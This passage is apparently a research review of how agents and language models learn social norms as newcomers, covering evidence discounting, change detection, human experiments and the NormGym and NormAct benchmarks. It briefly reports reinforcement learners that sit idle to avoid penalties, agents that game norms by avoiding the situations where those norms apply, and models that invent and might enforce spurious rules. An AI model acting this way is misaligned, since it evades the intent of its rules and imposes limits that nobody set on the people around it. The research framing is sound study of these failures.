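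The observation is 1 if a member follows the practice and 0 if not. Sarathy and colleagues update belief intervals with a rule of the same form, using p₂ in place of w. After n more observations, all the earlier ones have a combined weight of (1 − w)ⁿ.

The price of forgetting is noise. If a share p of members follows the practice and this share never changes, the estimate still fluctuates around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) × w/(2 − w)), provided that the observations are independent. For a practice that half of the members follow, this gives:

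| Weight of each new observation (w) | Observations until older evidence has less than half the weight | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.035 |

The faster learner's estimate will mostly lie between 27% and 73%, and the slower learner's between 43% and 57%, so learning ten times more slowly makes the estimate only about three times as precise.

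A sliding window keeps the last N observations at full weight and drops the rest. A window of 19 observations is exactly as noisy as discounting with w = 0.1. After a change, old evidence takes ten observations to fall below half the weight, compared with seven under discounting. But it is gone after 19, when discounting would still give it 14%. The window also stores 19 observations, whereas discounting stores only one number.

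Both methods of discounting old observations have trouble with norms that rarely apply. If an observation's weight falls as time passes, the learner will forget how to behave at funerals, much as the agents of Savarimuthu and colleagues drop a norm when they stop seeing sanctions for it. If the weight falls only with each new relevant observation, the learner will trust a ten-year-old estimate as much as a fresh one.

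Belief intervals can address this problem because they let a learner convert old evidence into ignorance. For example, a learner with the interval [0.9, 1] could move half of its committed mass to the full set of answers, which would widen the interval to [0.45, 1]. Sarathy and colleagues' update does not do this. If 50 members endorse a norm and the next seven reject it, the interval with p₂ at 0.1 is [0.48, 0.48]. This represents a precisely known, almost even split, even though the last seven members all rejected the norm.

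### Looking for a change, or expecting one

A learner can also keep all its evidence until something suggests that the norm has changed. Suppose 90% of readers have whispered instead of talking aloud, but only four of the last ten did. If the true share were still 90%, four or fewer would whisper in only about one in 7,000 groups of ten, so the learner has good reason to discard its older evidence. Seven or fewer would whisper in 7% of groups, so a learner that reacted to that would often throw away good evidence. However, a learner with a strict threshold might miss a norm that changes slowly.

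In *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022) distinguish such active detection from a passive strategy, in which the learner simply keeps updating. They consider active detection better for major changes. They mention a card-fraud detection system that uses the passive strategy because several changes happen every day. They also describe a system that keeps one long-lived classifier for gradual changes and several short-lived ones for sudden changes.

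A third approach is to include change in the hypotheses. Before each observation, the learner allows for a small probability h that the norm has just appeared or lapsed:

P(ban now) = (1 − h) × P(ban before) + h × (1 − P(ban before))

It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. With h = 0.01, the visitor who has heard 300 calls without a frown still puts the probability of a ban at about 4%, since the library might have just introduced one. One frown raises this to 51%, and a second at the next call raises it to 96%. A stray frown has the same effect, however, and it then takes about twelve calls without a frown to bring the probability below 10%. With h = 0.0001, the first frown would raise the probability to only 1%. The learner therefore needs some idea of how often norms change, which a newcomer may not have.

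Some norms switch back and forth according to a rule. *Normative Multiagent Systems* describes societies with several "normative states", each with its own prohibitions, and a rule for moving between them as circumstances change, such as from peacetime to wartime or from one level of cyber-attack to another. Such states can be necessary. Suppose a producer can serve one customer at a time and two customers keep asking. A fixed rule against serving one of them shuts that customer out for good, while a rule that forbids neither lets the producer neglect one forever. Taking turns solves the problem, but the prohibition has to change after each turn.

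A learner that knows such a rule can keep the norms it has already learned. If a library requires silence during exams and allows whispering otherwise, the learner can switch between the two norms, while one that relied on discounting would have to relearn them every term.

### Whether the order of evidence should matter

Discounting older statements conflicts with one of Olson's axioms, which he also defends with Forbus, that the order of statements should not matter. Suppose ten Flarps say in spring that shoes are required, and ten others say in autumn that they are not. A learner that ignores order concludes that the society is divided, whichever group spoke first. A learner that tracks change concludes that the requirement has probably lapsed, but if the order were reversed, it would conclude that shoes are probably now required.

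Dates can resolve most of this conflict, because a learner may not hear about events in the order they happened. If a visitor hears today how people behaved thirty years ago, discounting by order of arrival would give that account more influence than anything the visitor heard before it. A learner could instead record the date each statement refers to and reduce the statement's reliability according to its age before combining it with the others.

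Suppose reliability halves every six months. Karli said a year ago that shoes are not required, and Demarcus shouted "put on shoes!" today. Karli's reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.225, while Demarcus's stays at 0.3. Dempster's rule then gives 0.17 to "not obligatory", 0.25 to "obligatory" and 0.58 to the set of all three statuses. The learner rightly remains mostly uncertain, and the result is the same whichever statement it considers first.

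This solution requires the learner to store every statement with its date, because discounting a combined belief is not the same as combining discounted statements. Two agreeing statements with a reliability of 0.9 give a combined belief of 0.99, and halving that gives about 0.5. Halving each reliability first gives a belief of 0.7. The learner should also use only the latest statement from each member, so that a member who has changed her mind doesn't count on both sides. But many sources, such as an old sign on a wall, have no date.

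If observations are dated, the learner can use Olson's axiom to combine them and use their age to judge how reliable they are as evidence of today's norm. The designer still has to choose how fast reliability falls with age, which requires the same guess as before about how fast norms change.

### How people adapt to a new norm

People seem to discount some evidence faster than other evidence. In *Learning how to behave*, Hertz (2021) recruited 276 people for an online game in which four players collect stars on a grid. The other three players were computer programs, but Hertz did not tell participants whether these players were people. On each turn, a player could move or give up the move to "zap" anyone in the same row or column. For 147 participants, a zap put its target out of the game for three turns, and for the other 129, it gave its target a small bonus.

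The three programs either all zapped others or all refrained. After 70 turns, three programs with different colours and the opposite behaviour replaced them for another 70 turns. Hertz measured how often participants zapped when they could.

In the first half, participants adapted to whichever behaviour they saw. In the second half, they adapted to the new behaviour in every condition but one. Participants who had started among harmful zappers did not adapt when the new players left each other alone, although those who went from peaceful players to harmful ones did adapt.

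Hertz explains this with a model in which a participant estimates the probability that another player will zap. After a zap, the estimate moves towards 1, and after a missed opportunity it moves towards 0. The learning rates, which determine how far it moves, work like the weight w in discounting. On average, they were:

| Effect of a zap | Learning rate after a zap | Learning rate after a missed opportunity |
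|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Helpful | 0.44 | 0.30 |

At these rates, the weight of earlier evidence falls below half after two harmful zaps, but only after six occasions on which a player refrains from harm. Participants also generalised from one player to the others, more readily when a player harmed someone or withheld help. A model with this partial generalisation fitted their choices better than models in which people learn only about individuals or only about the group.

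Some of the difference between acts and omissions may be reasonable, since a player can refrain from zapping for many reasons. But the model excludes turns on which a player had nobody to zap or was heading for a star that no one else was closer to, so the most obvious reasons cannot explain the difference. Participants may also have discovered that harmful zaps remove rivals, and kept using them regardless of what others did. The interaction between the order of the norms and the effect of a zap was small, accounting for about 2% of the variance by the study's measure. Hertz studied only descriptive norms, so the result may not hold where members demand compliance.

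A designer has little reason to copy these learning rates. An agent that used them would be slow to notice that a society had abandoned a harmful practice, and might continue it after everyone else had stopped.

### Relearning what counts as vandalism

dos Santos and colleagues argue that an online community's idea of a violation changes as members join and interact. Their 2022 study tested whether a program could keep up, using 32,439 edits to Wikipedia articles, of which paid annotators had marked about 7% as vandalism. The program consists of several neural networks that vote on each edit. Because vandalism is rare, a single network could score well by accepting everything, so the program rebalances the data towards vandalism during training. One version learns from blocks of 512 edits and then discards them. The other updates after every edit.

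The researchers simulated a change of view halfway through the data. They sorted the vandalism in the second half into four groups of similar edits and relabelled the largest group, 618 of 1,197 edits, as acceptable. The table shows the share of edits that each version classified correctly:

| Edits | Blocks of 512 | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism, without a change | 91% | 86% |
| Vandalism, with a change | 87% | 78% |
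| Relabelled edits | 87% | 93% |

Both versions learned to accept most of the relabelled edits. The version that updates after every edit did better on them, but dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to its bias towards accepting edits in general, which also made it miss more vandalism. Neither version is ready to enforce a norm unaided. When the community's view had not changed, the version that learns from blocks of edits rejected 10% of acceptable edits. Acceptable edits are so common that only about four in ten of the edits it rejected would be vandalism.

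The test made the change easy to learn. No real members changed their minds, the new labels were consistent, and the program received the correct label for every edit. Newcomers usually see only scattered reactions, from members who may not yet agree that anything has changed. The program's check for change also measures only whether violations have become rarer relative to acceptable edits. If the community started accepting one kind of edit and banned another equally common kind, the check would miss the change, although continued training might still teach the program the new labels.

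Later, dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues (2023) studied learning across communities in *Cross-Community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation*. In a thesis, *A Multi-Scenario Approach*, dos Santos (2024) includes the emergence of entirely new classes of violation among the changes a system must learn.

Members may also change how they enforce a norm without changing the norm itself. Metanorms are informal rules about enforcement. The 2026 study *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms vary substantially across societies and that nobody yet knows how individuals learn them. If librarians stopped frowning at people who took calls and wrote to them afterwards instead, a learner that counted frowns would wrongly conclude that the ban on calls had lapsed. It could avoid this mistake by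 checking whether readers still leave the room to answer their phones.

### When a newcomer can never tell

Some newcomers cannot identify the norms however long they watch. *Normative Multiagent Systems* proves this with customers who all want the same thing from a producer that serves them one at a time. The newcomer, itself a customer, knows that the producer's norm is either to serve customers in a fixed rotation or to serve whoever has waited longest. The newcomer can see only who is currently asking to be served. Since customers ask again as soon as the producer has served them, both norms produce the same order forever.

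The newcomer can tell the two norms apart if it can cancel its request and ask again. Under the rotation, it keeps its place after the same customer, while in the queue it goes to the back, so other customers come between them. This is the weaker of the two grades of success described earlier, because a newcomer that never cancels will not learn which norm applies. If the rotation skipped every second customer, the newcomer would eventually recognise the norm whatever it did.

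A designer may want to know in advance which of these cases applies. A program can check the stronger guarantee, that the newcomer will succeed however it behaves, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the society and the list of candidate norms. It only has to look for two endless histories, one under the real norms and one under a rival set, that look identical to the newcomer.

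Checking whether the newcomer *can* succeed if it acts cleverly is harder, even though the guarantee is weaker. The program has to track the set of situations, under every candidate norm, that fit what the newcomer has seen so far. With 20 possible situations, there are more than a million such sets. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

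These results assume that the newcomer has a complete list of candidate norms and that members never break the real ones. If members sometimes broke them, a single act that conflicted with a candidate would no longer rule it out, and the newcomer would have to weigh probabilities. A newcomer who has identified the system of norms also may not know its current state. For example, a visitor may know that the library requires silence during exams but not whether exams have begun.

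### The newcomer's conduct as evidence

In the producer example, the researchers assume that the rotation expands to include the newcomer as soon as the producer sees it. The newcomer's arrival therefore slightly changes the norm it came to learn. In most societies, a newcomer influences norms less directly. Once it acts, the other members can use its conduct as evidence of the norms, just as it uses theirs.

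Testing a norm by breaking it is risky because the test can weaken the norm. If a newcomer answers a telephone to find out whether a ban on calls still holds, and nobody reacts, everyone who watched has also seen an unpunished call, which is evidence against the ban. Repeating the test often enough could weaken the ban itself. Asking a member would give the newcomer the information without setting an example.

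Several copies of the same agent can also mistake each other's conduct for independent evidence. Suppose ten people in an office follow a practice 30% of the time, and ten copies of an agent join them and follow it 50% of the time because they believe that is the norm. If each copy discounts with w = 0.1 and observes people and copies equally often, it will take about 14 observations on average to halve its error, instead of seven, because half of what it sees is other copies with the same error. If the people also adapt to what they see at the same rate, everyone will end up following the practice about 40% of the time.

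The copies could avoid the delay by ignoring one another, if they can tell which members are copies. But they would still learn from people who may have adapted to them. A learner could give more weight to members who have had little contact with the copies, or to records from before the copies arrived, though those records may be out of date.

Hertz's experiment is direct evidence that programs can influence people in this way. The programs outnumbered each participant three to one and all behaved alike, so a single agent in a large office would probably have much less effect. But if an agent misreads a norm and harms people as a result, others may copy its behavior and continue after the agent corrects its mistake.

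## How well current AI agents learn norms as newcomers

A language model may know a norm from its training text, or it may have worked the norm out in a particular place. Most tests measure only recall of norms from training. NormBank, for example, contains more than 150,000 norms that label a behaviour in a given setting as expected, normal or taboo. EgoNormia tests models on first-person videos. Both use familiar norms, so a model can do well on them without learning anything new.

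A newcomer also needs the second ability, which Li and colleagues call normative competence. An agent has it if it can detect sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them, and adjust its own behaviour and what it sanctions in others. This definition describes how an agent learns a norm, while Malle and colleagues' six requirements describe what an agent has once it knows one.

### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

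An agent may know a norm and still not think of it at the right moment. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in 550 simulated everyday scenes. The model sees each scene from an agent's viewpoint and receives an ordinary goal, such as going to a bin across the road. It then picks actions from a fixed list. The instruction doesn't mention any norm, but the scene contains evidence of one, in this case a zebra crossing. The agent can reach the goal whether or not it follows the norm. The eleven kinds of task include collecting a parcel where others are queueing and looking for a ball in somebody's bedroom.

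The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without a reminder, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Reminders helped considerably:

| Added to the instruction | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
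| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. Five general norms from NormBank, which a search program picked for each scene, raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A short description of the relevant objects and people raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that noticing the relevant evidence is harder for the model than knowing the norm.

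This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The descriptions were supposed to leave out the norm, but the bedroom description included an instruction to consider whether to go in. Even a neutral mention of a zebra crossing suggests that the crossing matters. Nobody checked whether the norms from NormBank were relevant to the scenes.

Some failures also had little to do with noticing a norm. When the instruction told the models to use the crossing, they did so in 38.7% of trials, compared with 37.3% without a reminder. Perhaps they had trouble planning a route over it. In another task, a lost agent has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent also asked somebody for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

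Without a reminder, no model put a mop back after cleaning the floor or washed a dish after eating from it. Both norms apply once the goal is complete, and a scene ends when the model decides it has finished. The models may have forgotten these duties or not seen them as part of the task. A person asked only to clean the floor might also leave the mop out for a while.

### An arbitrary norm in an unfamiliar community

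The norms in these scenes are widely known, so the results do not show whether a model can learn a new one. Li and colleagues designed *NormGym*, the grid test in which a newcomer joins a community with a hidden norm, to test this ability. Its 50 norms belong to four families, which concern where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and how they share doors, seats and space.

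The newcomer spends its 200 learning steps in a café. At each step, the model writes its reasoning, chooses a move, and states in words what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then takes its last belief into six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place it has not seen. The table shows how often it completed both errands without breaking the norm. The last column gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the researchers told it the norm.

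| Family (number of norms) | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, norm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation (11) | Use the door for your shirt colour | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
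| All, in the café | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |
| All, in a new place | | 51.3% | 40.7% | 16.7% | 88.7% |

The errands were easy. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them in the café, so most of its failures came from breaking the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it knew the norm, so it struggled mainly with learning the norm rather than following it. Four smaller models with freely available weights succeeded in at most 4% of episodes.

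The ranking of the top two models is uncertain. Each model learned each norm only once, so its score rests on 50 attempts at learning, even though the café had 150 test episodes. With so few attempts, the 11-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. The gap on queues is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation.

People scored 88%, but this isn't comparable with the models' scores because it counts only the best human performance on each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 participants, who each attempted two of 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If four people each have an even chance of success, at least one will succeed 94% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done no better than Opus 5. The best performance is enough to show that people can solve the tasks, which was the researchers' aim.

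### Learning from one's own violations

The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. The stronger models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps and changed little afterward, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves where the model could see them, and none drew a sanction. The model gave up the belief only when it received a sanction for a move of its own.

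A learner that used Bayes' rule would have dropped the belief much sooner. In *NormGym*, every violation draws a sanction, so a single unpunished move rules out a ban. Even a learner that expected only one violation in five to draw a sanction would have divided the odds of this ban by about 800 after 30 unpunished moves, which would have taken ten steps at about three moves per step.

The way the test presents evidence may explain part of this failure. At each step, the model receives a picture of the current scene and a written memory of the last ten steps. The memory lists where everybody stood, whether the model broke the norm, and up to five of the model's earlier violations. But in the prompts that Li and colleagues published, it does not record who else broke the norm. A red cross marks another agent who breaks the norm for only one step, and a model that overlooks it cannot look it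 up later. To learn from the 173 moves, the model would have had to check distances and shirt colours in each picture and notice that there was no cross.

A fairer comparison would list everyone's violations in the models' memory. If the models still learned mainly from their own, that would be stronger evidence that they neglect what happens to others. The participants used the same interface as the models but could remember what they had seen. Most said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

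The measurements of the models' beliefs may also be inaccurate. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every belief from 1 to 7 against the true norm. Human raters checked 300 of these grades and agreed with about 70%, but they saw each grade and the reasons for it first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

### Extra rules and irrelevant habits

A model that finds the norm may also add rules that don't exist. Opus 5's final beliefs often contained four or more rules. Of all these rules, 43% were spurious and 29% only repeated its instructions, such as to avoid collisions. When the norm was to queue in a line that bends left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added false rules that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep out of several areas.

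Opus 5 also had the highest success rate, so these extra rules cannot have hurt it much. An agent that avoids a harmless strip of floor only has to walk a little further. In a real office, it might puzzle its colleagues but would seldom offend them. Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian learners also followed many false norms without losing many permitted routes.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying the other agents. They took eight norms on which it had succeeded in every test and gave all the other agents an additional, unrelated habit. For example, when the norm concerned doors, seats or areas, the agents paused after every move. A model that copied everything would mistake pausing for a norm, even though nobody was sanctioned for moving without it.

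The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. It did worse on the other two, each of which banned the use of a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban. It had mistaken a descriptive norm for an injunctive one, as a visitor might on seeing a room full of silent readers. Some decline was to be expected anyway, because the researchers had chosen norms on which the model had a perfect score, and some of that success may have been luck.

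### Training agents for the test

Li and colleagues compared the language models with deep Q-networks, programs that learn by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. They trained a separate network for each norm, for a million steps instead of 200, and deducted points for violations and collisions. The networks completed both errands without a violation in 8.0% or 12.7% of café episodes, depending on their design.

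The networks could learn the errands but not how to do them within the norm. Without penalties, they completed almost every errand but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they completed few errands and spent about 55% of their steps waiting. In about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing but wait, which avoids violations.

The researchers also tried to teach the skill to a small language model with four billion parameters. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, so that it could not succeed by memorising norms. Training took place separately within each family, so the model had always practised on similar ones. The researchers compared four kinds of exercise:

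| Exercise | Success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list after reading what happened | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% |

The best result was seven successes in 51 test episodes (three for each of the 17 norms). The training did improve the skills the model practised. On norms it had not seen in training, the share of moves it judged correctly rose from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 84% with the combined exercise. But when it joined a community, its beliefs still hardly changed after it saw what others did.

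One possible reason is that the exercises started from situations that already contained the evidence. A newcomer also has to collect evidence, for instance by going to see what happens at the counter, and decide when to revise its belief. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may need new learning methods. They also note that their base model was small, so the same training might work better on a stronger one.

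### Conditions outside the test

*NormGym* makes learning easier than it would be in most real communities. Li and colleagues point out that the norm never changes, sanctions are public and immediate, and the other agents follow scripts. The simulated community also always includes an agent that ignores the norm during the learning phase, so there are violations to observe. Real newcomers may face noisy feedback, members who behave differently from one another, and several norms at once, some of which may be changing.

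In other ways the test is harder than real life. The newcomer can't ask about the norm, nobody tells it what it did wrong, and the model's training text doesn't help. In a real café, a model's first guess from its training text would often be right, and a waiter could correct it in a sentence. The scores measure how well models learn from observation and their own mistakes when they have no other help.

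*Reading the Room* supports the main result with a different test, in which community members are sanctioned without any indication of which rule they broke. It finds that language models have particular trouble learning arbitrary rules from observation alone, so the difficulty probably doesn't come only from reading pictures of a grid.

### Agents that record the norms they find

The models in these tests had only general instructions to infer a norm. Other researchers have built agents with special components for the task. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, presented what they believed to be the first such design for societies of language-model agents. Their agents live in Smallville, a simulated town. A few of them start with norms of their own and try to persuade the others. An agent learns a norm as follows:

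1. After a conversation, its language model looks for any norm that the conversation conveyed. If the agent has only watched something, it first writes down a thought about what it saw, then looks for a norm in that thought.
2. The agent records the norm in plain words, with a score from 1 to 100 for its importance and a label that marks it as descriptive or injunctive.
3. It checks that the record matches the conversation or thought, is not a duplicate, has the right label, and does not conflict with a norm that the agent already holds. If the record fails any of these checks, the agent does not adopt it.
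4. When the importance scores of its norms add up to more than a set limit, it merges related norms into more general ones.

Norms emerged every time Ren and colleagues ran the simulation. All the agents came to accept and follow some of these norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. One agent, a habitual smoker, accepted a ban on smoking indoors and later reminded someone else of it. Descriptive norms were harder to establish than injunctive ones, perhaps because people talk less about what everybody does than about what others ought to do.

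These results do not show how accurately the agents identify norms, because the town had no established norms for them to discover. The design also has two weaknesses for a newcomer. An agent can adopt a norm after a single conversation, without recording how many members support it. It also rejects any norm that conflicts with one it already holds, so it may be unable to correct a mistake or adapt when a norm changes. If the town later allowed smoking indoors, an agent that had accepted the ban would reject the new rule.

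Li and colleagues' agents avoid the second problem because they can rewrite their belief at every step. But apart from the belief itself, they keep only the last ten steps and a few of their own earlier violations, so they soon lose most of the evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues added a separate small model, NormPredictor, that generates a hint about which norm applies in a scene. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. Because it learned from examples of familiar norms, it would probably help little with an arbitrary one.

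Unlike Bayesian learners, none of these three designs counts the evidence for and against each possible norm. The two approaches could be combined. A language model can propose candidate norms in plain words, so a designer doesn't have to list them in advance. A separate program could then check every observed move against each candidate norm and update that norm's odds. Such a program would have counted the 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored, but it would still depend on the language model to propose the right norm and recognise violations of it.

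### Enforcing norms as well as following them

Li and colleagues' definition also requires a competent agent to adjust what it sanctions in others, but their test does not measure this because the newcomer cannot sanction anyone. Enforcement is central to the research agenda behind the definition. Its argument is that a society's norms, including its laws, depend on ordinary members responding to violations, for example by refusing to buy from a company that ignores court orders. If AI agents took over much of this trade and never refused anyone, people and companies would have less reason to comply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' warning about newcomers that ignore silly rules rests on a similar concern.

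The agenda also calls for agents that assess norms when they act instead of relying only on values from their training. They should predict what the community would regard as wrong and how likely punishment is. For unclear cases, the agenda proposes new institutions that give agents authoritative answers, as courts do for people, but faster. An agent that could consult one would not have to infer every rule from scattered sanctions. Such institutions would help little, however, with customs nobody has put into words.

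An agent that is good at predicting punishment will not necessarily comply. It could use the same skill to find violations that nobody will punish, so the agenda treats compliance as a separate property. Alcaraz describes a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games a norm by creating a situation where it no longer applies. For instance, a driver who may use the bus lane only with a passenger might pick up a stranger just to use the lane. Scores based on violations would not reveal this, because the agent never breaks the norm.

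Agents have strong reasons to wait before enforcing any rule. An agent that follows a spurious rule mostly inconveniences itself, but if it enforces the rule, it punishes people who have done nothing wrong, and other newcomers may take the punishment as evidence that the rule exists. Spurious rules made up 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, so an agent like it should probably ask a member before it sanctions anyone.
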